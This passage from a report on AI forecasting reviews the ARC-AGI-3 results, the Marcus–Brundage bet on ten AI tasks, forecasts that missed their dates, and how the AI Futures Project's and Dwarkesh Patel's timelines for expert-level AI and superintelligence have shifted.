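The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark comes closer to testing how models handle something new. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched it in March 2026, people could solve all the games and leading models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3% on the standard setup and 100% on one adapted for OpenAI's models. Nearly 30 points of the score therefore depended on the software around the model, and people need no such adaptation. The result is strong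 evidence that models can learn the rules of an unfamiliar game while playing it, but not that they can keep what they learn, since their weights do not change.

### The limits in the Marcus–Brundage bet

A bet from December 2024 provides a list of claimed limits with a deadline. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, agreed on ten tasks:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about it.
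2. Do the same for a new novel, beyond its literal text.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and solve original puzzles in it.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases.
6. Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description or by working with a non-expert.
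7. Write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help.
8. Write Oscar-calibre screenplays on the same terms.
9. Make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries on the same terms.
10. Convert mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, wins his bet with Gary Marcus if AI can do at least eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. AI can fail only two, so it must do at least one of the seventh, eighth and ninth, which are far beyond most people. Brundage will receive $2,000 for a charity of his choice if he wins and give $20,000 to one of Marcus's choice if he loses, so he needs a 91% chance of winning to break even. The 54 forecasters who answered the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance.

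In his reply to Altman in summer 2026, Marcus counted at most two tasks that AI could do. He is a party to the bet, and the judges have not ruled. His count predates the autumn's results, which are relevant to three of the tasks. ARC-AGI-3 is relevant to the fourth, although its games are much simpler than most commercial ones. The new mathematics might count towards the ninth, but the judges would have to decide how much people contributed. The Riemann proof came in a form that a computer can check, which suggests progress on the tenth, but to pass that task AI must convert 20 out of 20 papers from different areas of mathematics into such a form.

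Even if AI could now do all three, and none of them was already in Marcus's count, the total would be at most five. Most of the other tasks require perfect accuracy or work whose quality only people can judge. Cotra notes that agents have written a web browser and a C compiler, which would take people weeks or months, but the results were imperfect, and the sixth task allows no bugs.

Marcus has also made forecasts that held up. *2025 in AI predictions* records his prediction that no single system would solve more than four of the ten tasks by the end of 2025, and by his own later count he was right. His forecasts have been much more reliable on these tasks than on mathematics, where software can check the answers.

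### Dates that came too early

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists five prominent forecasts that it considers settled. The only success is the olympiad gold medal. The other four, with the deadlines they missed, are:

- Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would make radiologists obsolete (2021)
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human (2025)
- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code (2025)
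- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce (2025)

The site picks the most attention-getting forecasts, so one success in five is not a fair estimate of how often AI forecasts come true. The verdict on Altman is also debatable, because companies had evidently found work for agents by early February 2026. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by then, according to the AI Futures Project.

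Some forecasts that proved too early were much closer than the cautious ones. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Aidan McLau's forecast of a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. A later OpenAI model solved one about nine months after the deadline. The median researcher's forecast in the 2024 survey was 28 years too late.

Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" is still open. The company expected AI that could match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work alone for hours, days or even weeks by late 2026 or early 2027. A commenter on *2025 in AI predictions* points out that the forecast requires AI to do what such people can do in that time, which is much less than making a Nobel-level discovery. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* put the chance of the forecast coming true at around 6%.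 No model met Epoch AI's employee standard on any task in its November tests, which also makes an arrival by early 2027 look unlikely.

In a 2021 paper, Turchin extrapolated the performance of neural networks to roughly human level around 2025. By then, models matched people on many tests but still could not do a substantial share of cognitive work. Turchin was looking for the earliest plausible date for dangerous AI, however, so its absence in 2025 does not refute him. The paper also describes a bolder forecast from 2016, in which Shakirov extended the falling error rate on ImageNet, a test of image recognition, and expected AGI between 2021 and 2026. The error rate kept falling, from 7.8% in 2015 to 1.2% in 2020, and dropped below the human error rate. AGI did not follow, because recognizing images is only a small part of what people can do.

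Self-driving cars show how long the last stage can take even when the technology works. In April 2019, Musk said Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road in 2020. Tesla began a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, with safety monitors in the cars. Waymo had opened a fully driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 but expanded it slowly. METR estimates that the time horizon of Tesla's software doubles every 20 months, which fits this history. At that rate, a hundredfold improvement takes 11 years, compared with a little over two at the four-month rate for software tasks.

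### The AI Futures Project's changing dates

The AI Futures Project has moved its forecasts both earlier and later. The table gives its median forecasts, from *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, for when AI will at least match top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The project calls this AGI, but it is close to what this report calls superintelligence. The April 2026 row applies the shift of about a year and a half that the project announced that month.

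| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 (December) | 2050 (July) |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

When the January dates came out, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed his prediction from 2027. They were comparing the year he had previously considered most likely with a new median. A forecast that allows for very late dates has a median later than its most likely year, so part of the reported delay came from comparing two different statistics. But the medians did move later, and Kokotajlo's went from 2027 to the end of 2030 in the year to January 2026.

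New data and new judgements both contributed to the reversal in April. Kokotajlo shortened his estimate of the time horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him, so he also lowered the 80% horizon he thought an automated coder needed, from three years to one. At a four-month doubling time, the lower requirement alone brings the date forward by about six months.

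Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, moved their forecasts for the automated coder slightly earlier again in August, to November 2027 for Kokotajlo and January 2030 for Lifland. Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070, so the changes in his median were small compared with his uncertainty. The three also graded the *AI 2027* scenario again and found progress running at 70–90% of its pace. The scenario's largest error was about how much public attention AI would get, and China had not merged its AI projects as the scenario described. The scenario put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion.

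The group then moved its dates earlier, to 2027 or soon after, in response to METR's November report on Anthropic. Before the report, Lifland and colleagues note, Kokotajlo had not expected even a superhuman AI researcher until about the end of 2028. In less than two years, Kokotajlo's expected date for AI that surpasses top experts had moved more than three years later and then most of the way back. Forecasters should revise their dates when the evidence changes, but a date that can move by three years in response to a year's news is too uncertain to support a claim about a particular year.

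### Why Patel changed his mind

Dwarkesh Patel's estimate changed even faster. Early in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least "the better part of a decade" away. By November, he expected AI as good as the best human researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and superintelligence by 2030, plausibly as early as 2027.

Patel cites as evidence both the reported speed-up of research at Anthropic and OpenAI and the rapid progress in mathematics. Two years earlier, he had asked Amodei why models that knew so much did not make discoveries by connecting ideas from different fields. Models now make such discoveries in mathematics.

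None of this evidence measures learning on the job, the ability on which Patel based his 2025 forecast of 2032. His new date therefore depends on AI research either not needing that ability or producing it quickly. His agreement with the AI Futures Project is weaker support than two separate forecasts would be, because both relied on the METR report and Thomas Larsen, a co-author of *AI 2027*, helped Patel with the essay.

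### From benchmark scores to a singularity date

Forecasters have underestimated AI test scores so often that the median expert's predicted date for a new benchmark result is probably too late. Their record is much weaker evidence that a singularity is near, because a singularity depends on automated research continuing to speed itself up, which no benchmark result tests.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that participants' accuracy on the 38 settled short-term questions had close to zero correlation with how worried they were about human extinction by 2100. The study concerned risks, not singularity dates, and few of its questions were about AI. Still, it suggests that being right about a benchmark is not a good reason to trust someone's view of the 2030s.

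Failed early dates are also weak evidence against a singularity, because many things that people predicted too early happened later. Good wrongly expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and von Foerster's date for an infinite population passed in November 2026. These failures do show that a persuasive argument or a closely fitted curve is not enough to establish a date.

Kokotajlo has one of the best long-term records. His 2021 story *What 2026 Looks Like* described AI's development year by year. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) finds that the story's technical predictions mostly held up, including the change from chatbots to agents and the size of the largest training run in 2024, but that its predictions about politics, geopolitics and culture mostly did not. Nardo expects those areas to have a growing influence on how AI develops. The AI Futures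 Project's 2027 dates do not account for a deliberate slowdown, which is the kind of political event that even Kokotajlo has predicted poorly.
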